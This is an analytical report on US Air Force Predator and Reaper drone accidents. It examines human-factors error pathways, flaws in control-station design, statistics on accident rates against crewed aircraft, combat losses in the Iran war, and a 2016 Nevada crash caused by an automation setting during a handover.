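To find out whether the same weaknesses kept leading to the same errors, Tvaryanas and Thompson used principal component analysis, which finds categories that tend to occur together. The analysis produced four groups, which they called error pathways, that each joined one type of unsafe act to one or more latent failures. Two other groups, one for fatigue and one for motivation, contained only latent failures.

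Two of the four pathways accounted for 57 percent of the crew-related events, or about 27 of the 48, and both were consistent with the crew failing to perceive what was happening around the aircraft. Tvaryanas and Thompson traced most of the events to organisational factors and the technological environment (displays, controls and automation).

With 48 events and about 20 HFACS categories, some of these groups could be due to chance. A later analysis makes chance a less likely explanation for the link between displays and misperception. Tvaryanas and Maupin (2013), in *Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations*, applied the same method to Taranto's 88 accidents, none of which were in the earlier set. Their strongest group linked misperception errors with perceptual problems and the technological environment, although it explained only a tenth of the variation. The two studies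 share an author and a coding scheme, so the second is not a fully independent test.

Investigators nevertheless recorded misperception in only 17 of the 88 accidents, compared with skill-based errors in 46 and errors of judgment in 30. Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that this order is also usual in crewed aircraft. It is compatible with the pathway study, because skill-based errors include lapses of attention. A pilot who lets the airspeed decay has made a skill-based error, but may have done so because the display made the change hard to notice.

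### Seven seconds to switch off the autopilot

Anthony Tvaryanas listed the control station's faults in a 2004 report, which Williams summarises. Investigators discussed the design of displays and controls in 89 percent of Predator accidents, and named it as a cause in 44 percent of those.

The pilot's main display, a head-up display, showed flight data on top of the picture from the nose camera. The camera's view was 30 degrees wide, about the width of three fists held at arm's length, so a pilot turning towards a runway might not see it until the aircraft was nearly lined up. The flight data also became hard to read when the radio link was weak.

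The main display did not show whether the autopilot was on. If it was on, moving the stick had no effect. The pilot had to go through four menus on a lower screen to switch it off, which took about seven seconds on average. At the Predator's cruising speed of 70 knots, the aircraft covers more than 800 feet in that time.

These faults made each other worse. If the nose dropped unexpectedly and the pilot pulled back on the stick without effect, the pilot might conclude that the controls had failed, because the main display did not show that the autopilot was flying. The autopilot could also command manoeuvres too violent for the aircraft, in which case the pilot would have needed control immediately. It adjusted airspeed by raising or lowering the nose instead of changing engine power, contrary to Air Force standards, so a pilot could easily misread what it was doing.

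Some dangerous commands had no safeguard. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's working memory in flight. The key sequence that controlled the lights was almost the same as the one that cut the engine. Alarms were easy to miss, and some had no sound or gave invalid information. Pilots sometimes had to compare two values on different pages.

Williams classed six of his eight human-factors accidents as procedural errors, and found display problems in only two and alarm problems in one. The six include the erased memory. The pilot pressed the wrong keys, but a station that blocked the command in flight would have made the mistake harmless. Counts of procedural errors therefore include some accidents that a better station would have prevented.

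### Two aircraft with the same station

The Air Force used the same control station and crews with the same qualifications for the Predator and the Reaper. Taranto, and Tvaryanas and Maupin, treated this as a natural experiment. If the aircraft itself made the pilot's job harder or easier, the two types should have different patterns of human error.

| Recorded in the accident | Predator, 69 accidents | Reaper, 19 accidents |
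|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 49% | 63% |
| Judgment error | 36% | 26% |
| Misperception | 16% | 32% |
| Technological environment | 36% | 32% |
| Happened during landing | 35% | 68% |
| Filed under operations | 45% | 89% |

The two aircraft clearly differed in when accidents happened and how the Air Force filed them. The differences in human error were too small to rule out chance, given the number of accidents. Taranto concluded that human performance depends on the control station rather than the aircraft.

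The data do not support such a firm conclusion. Misperception was twice as common in the Reaper accidents, but Tvaryanas and Maupin themselves warn that with only 19 of them, even a real difference of that size could be statistically insignificant. The comparison also could not measure the effect of the station, because every crew used the same one. Measuring that effect would require accidents of one aircraft type flown from two different stations.

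Comparing accidents within the set gives better evidence that the control station contributed to crew errors. When investigators had recorded a problem with the technological environment, the odds of a judgment error were about 3 times as high and the odds of a misperception nearly 8 times as high. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, from 1.2 to 8.4 for judgment and from 2 to 31 for misperception. As with the 221 accidents, the association may partly reflect how investigators explain errors.

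But investigators may have overlooked the station in many accidents. To check the coding, Taranto had a specialist in aerospace medicine and one in physiology recode 12 of the 88 reports. The original investigators had recorded a problem with the technological environment in three of the 12. One specialist found it in seven and the other in six, and both found it in four of the nine reports where the investigators had not. The sample was very small, and Tvaryanas, a long-standing critic of the station, helped with the check. Still, if investigators missed the station's part at the same rate in all 57 reports without that code, the station contributed to about 56 of the 88 accidents, or 64 percent, instead of the recorded 35 percent.

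### A demonstrator that went to war

The Air Force acquired the Predator through an "advanced concept technology demonstration", a type of programme meant to get promising technology to users quickly. According to Jaussi and Hoffmann, Tvaryanas and Thompson found that this haste affected the control station's design, the technical manuals and the first training courses. Giese and colleagues found that commanders wanted Predators in combat so urgently that the Air Force ordered large numbers in an early configuration intended for testing.

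Testers normally find a fault such as the four menus while it is still cheap to correct. The Predator's crews found such faults during operations, when the Air Force was already using the stations and had trained crews on them. The Air Force later used the station for the Reaper too, which entered service in 2007 and cruises at nearly three times the Predator's speed. Williams noted that the companies that designed drone interfaces were mostly not aircraft manufacturers and had largely ignored established cockpit design.

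The coding of the 88 accidents partly reflects this history. Investigators cited the management of resources and purchasing in 39 of them, or 44 percent. That category also covers shortages of staff and money, so it does not show how many of the 39 resulted from rushed procurement.

When Williams wrote in 2004, the Air Force was already developing a head-up display modelled on those in fighters, but the new design did not correct all the faults. Accident reports describe some later changes. By 2016, the Reaper had visible and audible stall warnings and automatic stall protection. A pilot could also switch off every autopilot mode with one command, but this also switched off the stall protection, which contributed to a crash in Nevada in June 2016. By 2023, the aircraft could take off and land automatically, and a loud beep and a red warning alerted the crew when they lost the link to it.

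These changes addressed several of the old complaints but gave crews more automated functions to keep track of. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash at Kanoya, Japan, on 22 August 2023 describes how quickly a crew can lose track of them. The pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the Reaper was too high on its approach, so he landed it by hand. It touched down normally, and he pulled the throttle back to idle.

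Three seconds after touchdown, the station lost its link to the aircraft. As programmed, the Reaper applied full power and took off again. The standard procedure was for the pilot to push his throttle forward to match, or for the crew to switch off the ground antenna so that the autopilot would keep control. The crew did neither. Six seconds after the aircraft left the ground, the link came back and returned control to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. The engine dropped to idle, and the aircraft slowed and stalled. Eleven seconds after regaining control, the pilot applied full power but also pulled the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse. The Reaper hit the runway 33 seconds after it had first touched down.

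The board named two causes: the loss of the link, and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure. A researcher who assigns one main cause to each accident could defend either choice.

### Crew errors in public reports since 2022

In other recent crashes, boards put more of the blame on crews. A Reaper crashed near Câmpia Turzii in Romania on 14 July 2022 after its control systems malfunctioned shortly after take-off. The board blamed pilot error, citing "channelized attention" and poor "basic airmanship", as Air Force Times' *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023) reported. But according to Air Combat Command, which oversees most Reaper units, the malfunctions had first given the crew false indications, and the crew then misdiagnosed the emergency. They cut the fuel to the engine, which left them with no thrust for a second attempt at landing.

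On 11 February 2024, a Reaper crashed just beyond a runway in Africa during take-off, a loss of $25.8 million according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. Thrust was falling when the pilot took manual control, and he made an emergency radio call before dealing with the falling thrust. Investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and found that he could probably have saved the aircraft by moving the throttle within 18 seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. Poor coordination had also distracted the crew from their checklists before take-off.

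Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* attributes the loss of a Reaper off the Middle East on 3 September 2023 to an inexperienced pilot's errors, which an overbearing supervisor made worse. In California in January 2023, a contractor's pilot made an error that cut the connection to the aircraft, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*.

Including Kanoya, boards blamed the crew at least partly for five published crashes since 2022. Four other published losses in this period began with an engine or propeller failure. A handful of published reports is not enough to calculate a meaningful share, although five out of nine, or 56 percent, is similar to the older shares. The Air Force Safety Center recorded nine Class A drone accidents in 2023 alone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller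 Mishap* (2025). Reports can also take a long time to appear. The Kanoya board finished its work 21 months after the crash.

### Engines that failed in flight

In three of the four mechanical losses, investigators could not determine why the part had failed because they did not have the wreckage. One Reaper crashed at sea in fiscal 2023 after engine trouble, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In another loss, on 29 November 2023, fuel flow dropped suddenly because of a fault in the fuel control unit, which meters fuel to the engine. Air Combat Command could not identify the fault.

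The loss of 16 December 2024 has a clearer mechanical explanation. A Reaper was cruising over the Mediterranean when its engine torque fell to zero within one second. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) found that a coupling between the engine and the propeller had failed. Two sensors were reporting different but accurate speeds, which is possible only if the propeller has disconnected from the engine. Some news reports said the propeller broke off, but Air & Space Forces Magazine later corrected its own story to say that it had not.

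The crew pushed the throttle to full power 28 seconds after the failure, to no effect. They worked through checklists for about 16 minutes, shut the engine down when a sensor detected metal in the oil, and brought the aircraft down in the sea. The crew could not have reconnected the propeller. The manufacturer, General Atomics, suspected a retaining ring with a history of wear, but investigators could not confirm this without the wreckage.

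The loss of a Reaper on 31 August 2025 is harder to classify. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, which the board president signed on 6 August 2026, attributes it to a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit. The wire probably sent a stray voltage to a valve, which closed and cut off the fuel. The aircraft was returning to base in the Middle East after about 19 hours in the air, on its first flight since mechanics had replaced the engine.

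The Reaper's pilot had just taken the controls to give a colleague a break. The aircraft tried to restart its engine after five seconds and again nearly six minutes later. The crew then tried twice by hand, although their checklist required only one attempt. They chose a flat, isolated area and landed with the wheels down, but the landing gear collapsed. US forces destroyed the wreck where it lay. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, concluded from the report that the crew had no hope of saving the aircraft once the fuel stopped.

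Nobody had told the crew that the engine was new, and the Air Force does not require a check flight after an engine change on the Reaper, as it does for most aircraft types. Neither omission probably mattered here, because the engine ran normally for almost 19 hours, far longer than a normal check flight, and the crew could not have opened the valve even if they had known about the new engine. An earlier inspection might have made a difference. General Atomics knew of other chafed wires in these units, but Honeywell, the engine company, does not remove the unit's top cover during a standard inspection.

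The board nevertheless listed three HFACS codes as relevant: a hazardous automated system, inadequate planning or briefing, and inadequate procedures or guidance. It defined the codes without linking them to events, and elsewhere wrote that it had no evidence that planning was a factor. This would count as a human-factors accident under the rule behind the 59 percent in Taranto's data, although the stated cause is a damaged wire and the board found no crew error.

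## Comparing the Reaper's accident rate with crewed aircraft

The Reaper's accident rate is a separate measure from the share of its accidents that involve crew error. The Air Force Safety Center lists 62 Class A flight mishaps for the Reaper in 2,673,310 flight hours up to the end of fiscal 2021, a lifetime rate of 2.32 per 100,000 hours.

That average includes the Reaper's early years, when its accident rate was very high. Jaussi and Hoffmann give the yearly figures up to fiscal 2017 in an appendix. The Air Force later raised its count for 2015 from 10 to 11 and its count for 2017 from 4 to 6. With those corrections, the record divides as follows.

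| Fiscal years | Class A mishaps | Flight hours | Rate per 100,000 hours | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2009 | 10 | 52,394 | 19.1 | 9 to 35 |
| 2010–14 | 14 | 596,030 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| 2015–17 | 22 | 730,568 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.6 |
| 2018–21 | 16 | 1,294,318 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Total | 62 | 2,673,310 | 2.3 | 1.8 to 3.0 |

The Reaper's rate in the last four years was about half its lifetime rate. The Air Force's crewed aircraft had 1.34 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2020 and 1.18 in fiscal 2023.

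### Lucky years and unlucky ones

The intervals in the table treat accidents as a Poisson process, as Ferguson did in his simulation of the Pioneer. If a fleet has *λ* accidents a year on average, the chance of exactly *k* in a given year is:

P(*k*) = *λ*^*k* × *e*^(−*λ*) ÷ *k*!

The 95 percent interval excludes averages so low that the chance of the actual count or a higher one would have been under 2.5 percent, and averages so high that the chance of the actual count or a lower one would have been under 2.5 percent.

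The interval for a single year is very wide. The Reaper had 11 Class A mishaps in 2015, which is consistent with an underlying average of 5.5 to 19.7 a year, and 2 in 2018, which is consistent with 0.2 to 7.2. The two intervals overlap, so these counts alone don't prove that the aircraft became safer.

The Reaper averaged 5.4 accidents a year in 2015–21. If the underlying rate had stayed constant at that level, there would have been about a 15 percent chance of at least one year with 11 or more accidents, and roughly an even chance of at least one with 2 or fewer. But bad luck probably doesn't fully explain the 2015 total, because the Reaper flew only about 200,000 hours that year. At the average hourly rate for the seven years, the expected number of accidents in 2015 was less than four, and the chance of 11 or more was about 2 in 1,000.

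Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* gives an average of 7.2 Class A mishaps a year for the same seven years. The Safety Center's table lists 38 in that time, an average of 5.4. No whole number of accidents over seven years averages 7.2, so the magazine's figure is probably an error.

### Drones and crewed aircraft since 2021

The Air Force has not updated its public Reaper table since fiscal 2021, and later figures cover all its drones together. Air Force Times (2024) reported that uncrewed aircraft had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2023, about two and a half times the crewed rate of 1.18. The uncrewed rate was the highest since 2016.

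The Air Force counted nine drone accidents in 2023. The confidence interval for a count of nine is about 4 to 17, which puts the underlying drone accident rate somewhere between 1.3 and 5.5. Drones were therefore probably more accident-prone than crewed aircraft that year, but their rate could have been only slightly higher or more than four times as high.

The gap looks wider when only destroyed aircraft are counted. Ten Air Force aircraft were destroyed in fiscal 2023, six of them Reapers. If nine accidents correspond to a rate of 2.91 per 100,000 hours, the drones flew about 309,000 hours, so the Air Force lost about 1.9 Reapers per 100,000 drone hours. The rate for all ten losses was 0.58 per 100,000 hours, which puts the crewed loss rate at no more than about 0.3. Reapers in Class A mishaps are destroyed more often than crewed aircraft, many of which are repaired at great expense.

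*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that drone accidents have increased since a low point in 2018. The Air Force recorded 3 accidents that year, 6 in each of the next three years, 4 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 7 in 2024, and 3 in 2025 by August. But almost any series rises if it starts from its lowest year, and the total changed little between 2019–21, with 18 accidents, and 2022–24, with 20.

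The Air Force's mishap figures for crewed and uncrewed aircraft together have improved since fiscal 2024. That year's rate of Class A flight mishaps was the highest in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. In 2025 the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade. It had 11 in fiscal 2026 up to late May, the lowest rate so far this decade.

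### Old fleets and young ones

Earlier comparisons with crewed aircraft were much less favorable to drones. Tvaryanas and Thompson, whom Jaussi and Hoffmann quote, calculated that in the five years to fiscal 2005 the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, and 1.6 for the A-10, a ground-attack jet. They chose the U-2 and A-10 because their missions were similar to the Predator's.

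The flight hours behind these rates differ widely. The U-2 flew about 65,000 hours in the period, so its rate of 3.0 represents about two lost aircraft. The A-10's 1.6 represents about nine, and the Predator's 14.2 about 17 or 18. The Predator's loss rate was clearly higher than the A-10's, but with only two U-2 losses, nobody can tell whether it was twice the U-2's rate or twenty times as high.

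Jaussi and Hoffmann raised a different objection, that the Predator had flown far fewer hours than the A-10. Over those five years the Predator fleet's total flight hours rose from 17,476 to 140,735, while the A-10's rose from 3.8 million to 4.4 million. New aircraft tend to crash more because crews are still learning to fly them and engineers have not yet found the weak parts. Air Force Times (2018) reported that the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk all started with high accident rates, which fell sharply as operators gained practice and then levelled out.

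The Reaper's later record supports the objection. By the end of fiscal 2021, accidents had destroyed 43 Reapers, or 1.6 per 100,000 flight hours, the same as the A-10's loss rate in the older comparison. The Reaper's rate includes its first years, which were much worse.

The U.S. Air Force made a similar case for its drones in *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, which compares them with the F-16 and F-15 fighters at the same stage of development and gives early rates of 3.68 for the F-16 and 1.26 for the F-15. Those rates are surprisingly low compared with the Safety Center data that Jaussi and Hoffmann used, in which the F-16 had a cumulative rate of 15.3 after 150,000 hours and the F-15 had 10.6. These higher rates would have made the Air Force's argument much stronger.

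The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* reports that the Reaper and Global Hawk had lower lifetime accident rates than the F-16. Comparing lifetime rates favours the drones, because the F-16's rate still includes its many crashes of the early 1980s.

### The Reaper and six crewed aircraft at equal hours

Jaussi and Hoffmann tried to remove the effect of age by comparing aircraft types at the same total flight hours. They calculated cumulative rates for the Reaper and six crewed types by dividing each type's Class A mishaps up to that point by its flight hours. They did this first at 100,000 hours and then at totals each 50% higher than the last, up to 1,139,063 hours. The U-2, B-1 bomber and F-22 fighter had not flown that much, so their comparisons stop earlier.

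The table compares each pair at the last point they share. The accident counts are derived from the yearly data in the study's appendix.

| Crewed aircraft | Flight hours | Its accidents and rate | Reaper's accidents and rate | Did the study find a significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 1,139,063 | 77 (6.8) | 40 (3.5) | Yes |
| F-15 | 1,139,063 | 44 (3.9) | 40 (3.5) | No |
| A-10 | 1,139,063 | 44 (3.9) | 40 (3.5) | No |
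| U-2 | 506,250 | 31 (6.1) | 21 (4.1) | No |
| B-1 | 506,250 | 22 (4.3) | 21 (4.1) | No, narrowly |
| F-22 | 225,000 | 13 (5.8) | 14 (6.4) | No |

The Air Force's later revision adds about one accident to the Reaper's 40, which changes nothing important.

To decide which differences were significant, Jaussi and Hoffmann used a chi-square goodness-of-fit test. At each point they squared the difference between the two aircraft's rates and divided it by the rate of whichever aircraft had the lower total. They then added up the results:

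χ² = Σ (difference in rates)² ÷ (lower aircraft's rate)

If the sum exceeded a critical value, they counted the difference as significant. They acknowledged that this was not a typical use of the test and said they meant it to describe the comparisons, not to support statistical conclusions.

Their caution was justified, because the result depends on the unit in which the rates are stated. The test is designed for counts of separate events. With rates, changing the unit from 100,000 hours to a million multiplies χ² by ten, while the critical value stays the same. For the comparison with the F-15, χ² is 3.56 per 100,000 hours, far below the critical value of 12.59. Per million hours, the same accidents give 35.6, which is highly significant. For the B-1, χ² is 9.42 and the critical value is 9.49, so stating the rates per 101,000 hours would be enough to make the difference significant.

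Cumulative rates also count early accidents repeatedly. An accident in the Reaper's first 100,000 hours is part of the rate at all seven points, while one after a million hours affects only the last. This explains why the difference between the Reaper and the B-1 came close to significance even though the two aircraft had 22 and 21 accidents after the same number of hours. The Reaper's early accident rate was much higher, and about three-quarters of the B-1's χ² comes from the 100,000-hour point. When Jaussi and Hoffmann repeated the test per 150,000 hours, they had to drop that point, and χ² fell to 3.30.

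They added a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the rates of both aircraft together and checks whether one aircraft's rates tend to be higher. The result doesn't depend on the unit used for the rates, but the test also assumes independent observations, so it doesn't solve the problem of repeated counting.

A simpler check uses the accident counts in the table. If two fleets with the same underlying rate fly the same number of hours, the difference between their counts will rarely exceed twice the square root of their combined count. The F-16 and the Reaper had 117 accidents between them, which gives a limit of about 22. The F-16 had 37 more than the Reaper, so it really did have the worse record. None of the other differences comes near its limit. The study's main findings therefore hold up, although its test was unsuitable.

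The figures show no clear difference between the accident rates of the Reaper and the F-22, but there were too few accidents to conclude, as Jaussi and Hoffmann did, that crews can operate a drone like the Reaper about as safely as a very sophisticated crewed aircraft like the F-22. With 14 accidents against 13, the Reaper's underlying rate could be half the F-22's or two and a half times as high.

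The F-16, F-15 and A-10 also passed a million hours in the mid-1980s, when the Air Force as a whole had more accidents. Jaussi and Hoffmann accepted this criticism for those three but pointed out that it doesn't apply to the F-22, which reached 100,000 hours only a year after the Reaper.

The Air Force had flown Predators for about a decade before the Reaper arrived, and the Reaper used the same control station and similarly qualified crews, so it was also not an entirely new system. Jaussi and Hoffmann excluded the A-7 attack jet because the Navy had flown it before the Air Force did, and its early faults were already known. By the same reasoning, the Reaper also had a head start, although the accident record from its first 52,394 hours shows little sign of one.

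On this evidence, the Reaper had an ordinary accident record for a new military aircraft. The 2023 rates are more relevant than the F-16's troubles in 1982 for judging whether the Reaper is now as safe as the crewed fleet.

### Hours, landings and missions

All these rates use flight hours, which suit engine failures better than landing errors, because even a very long flight has only one landing. Suppose a Reaper flies for 16 hours at a time, a fighter flies for 1.6, and both have 2.32 accidents per 100,000 hours. The Reaper has an accident about every 2,700 flights and the fighter about every 27,000, so the fighter is ten times safer per flight. This matters for the Reaper because 13 of the 19 Reaper accidents in Taranto's data happened during landing. It would be fairer to count landing accidents per landing and engine failures per hour, and report the two separately.

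Others have complained that the comparisons are too hard on drones. An Air Force colonel named Montgomery told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was "unfair" to regard the Predator's accident rate as high. He said that an average F-16 wing with 72 aircraft flew about 15,000 hours a year in combat, while his much smaller Predator fleet was flying about ten times that.

This difference in flight hours is a good reason not to compare numbers of accidents. At the Predator's rate at the time, 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, his fleet would have had about ten accidents a year, and an F-16 wing would have had one. But the difference doesn't excuse the accident rate, which already accounts for how much the fleet flies.

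Missions also differ. Fighters practise hard turns close to other aircraft, while a Reaper spends most of its time circling, so an equal accident rate reflects better on the fighter. Some analysts prefer to compare the unarmed Predator with the MC-12, a crewed propeller aircraft that the Air Force uses for surveillance. Jaussi and Hoffmann rejected the MC-12 because it is a version of a business aircraft that civilians had flown for decades. Their objection makes sense for a study of how new aircraft mature, but the MC-12 would be better for judging which aircraft does the same work more safely today.

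Commanders and crews may also take risks with a drone that they would not take with people on board. On 29 March 2013, a Predator was supporting troops northeast of Kandahar in Afghanistan when a weather technician advised the crew to leave by 10:00 because of an approaching front. A nearby base then expected an attack, and the crew and the technician agreed to stay up to half an hour longer. Lightning struck the ground within ten nautical miles at 9:56. The crew began to leave at 10:28. The aircraft entered cloud seven minutes later and lost its satellite link four minutes after entering. Investigators concluded that lightning damaged the aircraft's electrical circuits, and found no evidence that human factors contributed.

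Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the lack of physical danger to the crew may have influenced the decision to stay. If so, staying may still have been reasonable, because the soldiers below were in danger and the Predator's crew was not. The crash still counts against the drone's safety record. Part of any gap in accident rates between drones and crewed aircraft may reflect risks that commanders were willing to accept, and the rates cannot show how large that part is.

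### How an accident becomes Class A

According to the Air Force Safety Center, the cost threshold for a Class A mishap rose from $1 million to $2 million around 2010 and has been $2.5 million since October 2019. An accident that did $1.5 million of damage would have been Class A in 2008 and Class B in 2012, so the Class A rate could fall without any improvement in safety.

The Safety Center counted 78 Class A Predator mishaps between 1994 and October 2010, and 19 after that. Greg Grigson, one of its analysts, attributed the Predator's falling accident rate to better pilot training and changes to the airframe. Both may have helped, but the threshold for a Class A mishap had also doubled.

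Rising prices have the opposite effect. The Navy's Class A mishaps rose from 8 in fiscal 2019 to 16 in fiscal 2021. FLYING's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* reports that the Naval Safety Center partly blamed more expensive aircraft parts, which push more accidents over the Class A threshold. This especially affects the most expensive crewed aircraft. Air Force Times describes a flashlight that did about $4 million of damage when an F-35's engine sucked it in. That accident happened on the ground, so it would not count in the flight-mishap rate, but a bird can do the same kind of damage in the air. A Predator costs $2.4 million without its sensors, so it would almost have to be destroyed to suffer that much damage.

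The thresholds matter less for the Reaper because accidents destroyed 43 aircraft up to 2021, and the destruction of an aircraft this large counts as Class A whatever it cost. Even if a higher threshold had excluded all the other Class A mishaps, the lifetime rate would have fallen only from 2.3 to 1.6. The number of destroyed aircraft is therefore a better measure than the number of Class A mishaps for comparisons over several decades.

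Deaths and permanent disabilities also count, and a crewed aircraft puts more people in danger. The Air Force's deaths for fiscal 2023 include a civilian who fell ill while flying on a C-17 transport. A Reaper carries no one, but it can still hurt people on the ground. In September 2023, a Reaper's spinning propeller killed a test engineer during ground testing. Investigators found she had been wrongly trained to take readings from the aircraft with its engine running. Counting deaths and permanent disabilities probably raises crewed rates slightly compared with drone rates.

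For small drones, Class A rates are nearly useless, because even a total loss usually does not count as Class A. Army Times counted 69 Shadow accidents in 2011, when the fleet flew 126,874 hours, a rate of 54 per 100,000 hours. Only one of them, the collision with a C-130, was Class A, so the Class A rate was 0.8 per 100,000 hours. On that measure the Shadow would look safer than the Air Force's crewed aircraft.

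In 2025 the Pentagon adopted a policy of treating small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. It is unclear whether this will change what units report, but they may report fewer of the less costly accidents, because a unit that can replace a broken drone has less reason to write up a minor crash. The Class A comparison will hardly change, because small drones were mostly missing from it already and the policy does not cover aircraft as large as the Reaper.

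### Reapers lost over Iran

Excluding losses to enemy action made little difference to the Reaper's record until 2026, when the war with Iran destroyed Reapers far faster than accidents ever had.

Reported Reaper losses rose during the year. In April, Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* counted at least 16 lost over Iran. Chomsky's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum*, an account of a Senate hearing in May, reported at least 24. Waje (2026), in *US lost roughly 25% of its MQ-9 Reaper drones in Iran war*, put the number at 45 or more by August.

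The best available count comes from the Congressional Research Service. *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (Scanlon, 2026) reported in October that the service had listed 81 US aircraft as lost or damaged. Of these, 45 were Reapers, according to *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (Army Recognition, 2026). About as many Reapers were therefore lost or damaged in less than a year of the war as accidents had destroyed up to 2021.

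Excluding these losses is reasonable when measuring the aircraft's reliability or how well crews fly it, because a missile hit isn't evidence about either. But estimates of how many Reapers the Air Force must buy to maintain its fleet should include them. The Air Force had 230 Reapers in September 2024 and, by Chomsky's account, about 135 in May 2026, below a stated minimum of 189. He put accidental losses, including those from weather and communications failures, at only three or four a year.

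Combat losses also reflect how commanders use drones. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, told Task & Purpose that he would much rather lose "robot planes" than send 100 aircraft to rescue one pilot. Crewed aircraft that stay out of dangerous airspace have fewer combat losses partly because commanders send drones there instead.

Combat losses are not always easy to distinguish from accidents. Waje reports that communication failures caused some of the Reaper losses in the Iran war. If a radio link failed by itself, the crash was an accident and counts toward the mishap rate. If Iranian jamming broke the link, investigators could reasonably attribute the loss to enemy action, but with the wreckage in Iran or at sea, they may be unable to tell which happened. In a year with 300,000 flight hours, each loss reclassified from combat to accident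 adds 0.33 per 100,000 hours to the Reaper's rate, so five would add more than the crewed rate of 1.18.

The Safety Center's figures for 2026 are hard to interpret for this reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine used them to report that 14 Air Force aircraft had been destroyed by late May, and linked the number to the war. But reported Reaper losses alone had already reached at least 24, so the 14 cannot include every combat loss and may not include any.

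Accident statistics for crewed aircraft can also omit losses. An F/A-18 fighter fell off the aircraft carrier USS Truman during combat operations in April 2025. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that the Navy, following its own rules, did not record the loss as a mishap.

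## Four crashes involving handovers and automated functions

Accident rates and the shares of accidents attributed to human factors do not show how the crew and the automated functions interacted on a particular flight. Four cases from 1999 to 2026 show these interactions in more detail. In two of them, the problem arose in a handover, in which one crew or control station passes a flying aircraft to another.

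Handovers are routine for the Air Force's larger drones. Jaussi and Hoffmann describe a 2013 Predator flight in which a crew in Afghanistan handled the take-off and passed the aircraft to a crew in Fargo, North Dakota, about 25 minutes later. When a second ground control station takes over a drone, its own switches and stored settings can take effect, and they may not match the ones the aircraft has been flying on. Two pilots swapping seats in a crewed aircraft don't have this problem, because the switches stay where they were.

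### Nevada, June 2016: a minimum altitude nobody mentioned

On 7 June 2016 a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras, were setting up a Reaper over the Nevada Test and Training Range for a student's flight. The sky was clear and the aircraft had no faults. Both crew members were qualified instructors, and the pilot had 767 hours on the Reaper and the sensor operator 2,407.

A separate crew had launched the aircraft. The two crews discussed the handover by telephone beforehand, but no rule required them to mention preset minimum altitudes, according to the U.S. Air Force board that investigated the crash. The Reaper was holding 8,500 feet above sea level when the second crew took control. They had not noticed that their station had a preset minimum of 9,000 feet.

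In "altitude hold", the Reaper's autopilot flies at whichever is higher, the altitude the crew has commanded or the minimum:

target altitude = max(commanded altitude, minimum altitude)

The stored minimum had no effect until the station sent it to the aircraft. The crew sent it by accident during their handover checklist. One step was to change the "lost link" heading, which is part of the route the aircraft flies by itself if it loses its radio link. That setting was in the same menu as the minimum altitude, and changing any value in the menu sent all of them. The target altitude became 9,000 feet, and the Reaper began to climb.

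| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:11 | The crew takes control at 8,500 feet |
| 22:28:19 | The crew changes the lost-link heading; the station also sends the 9,000-foot minimum, and the Reaper climbs |
| 22:28:44 | At about 8,900 feet, the sensor operator remarks on the climb; the pilot selects "landing configuration" |
| 22:28:53 | The pilot works out that the minimum altitude caused the climb, and cuts power from 30 to 6 percent; airspeed has fallen 14 knots |
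| 22:29:05 | The crew changes the minimum to 8,000 feet; airspeed has fallen another 9 knots |
| About 22:29:10 | The Reaper starts to descend |
| 22:29:15 | The pilot notices the low airspeed and raises power to 97 percent |
| 22:29:20 | The station loses its steady data from the aircraft, and the pilot's video freezes |
| 22:29:47 | The Reaper hits the ground in a steep dive |

The pilot thought the climb was a malfunction. Landing configuration was a quick way to get manual control, but it also switched off altitude hold, airspeed hold and the automatic protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings no longer produce enough lift to keep it up.

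The command also caused the station to hold the Reaper's nose 9.5 degrees up, where it had been during the climb. Engine power fell from 100 percent to about 30, the setting of the pilot's manual control. Together, the high nose and low power slowed the aircraft to its stall speed in about nine seconds.

By then the pilot had correctly worked out why the aircraft had climbed. He wanted to descend without gaining speed, so he reduced power further and went back to the menu to lower the minimum. This probably had no effect, because the minimum applied to altitude hold, which he had already switched off. The aircraft started to descend about five seconds after the crew changed the setting, presumably because it was stalling, but the crew would have expected a descent after lowering the minimum.

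The station displayed a yellow stall warning, then a red one with a sound. The crew had 28 seconds between the approach to the stall and the loss of control. The sensor operator told the pilot that the aircraft was stalling, and the pilot added power but did not follow the stall-recovery procedure. He later told investigators, "At that moment in time I was prioritizing the [handover] checklist."

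If the crew had left the controls alone when they noticed the climb, the autopilot should have levelled off about 100 feet higher.

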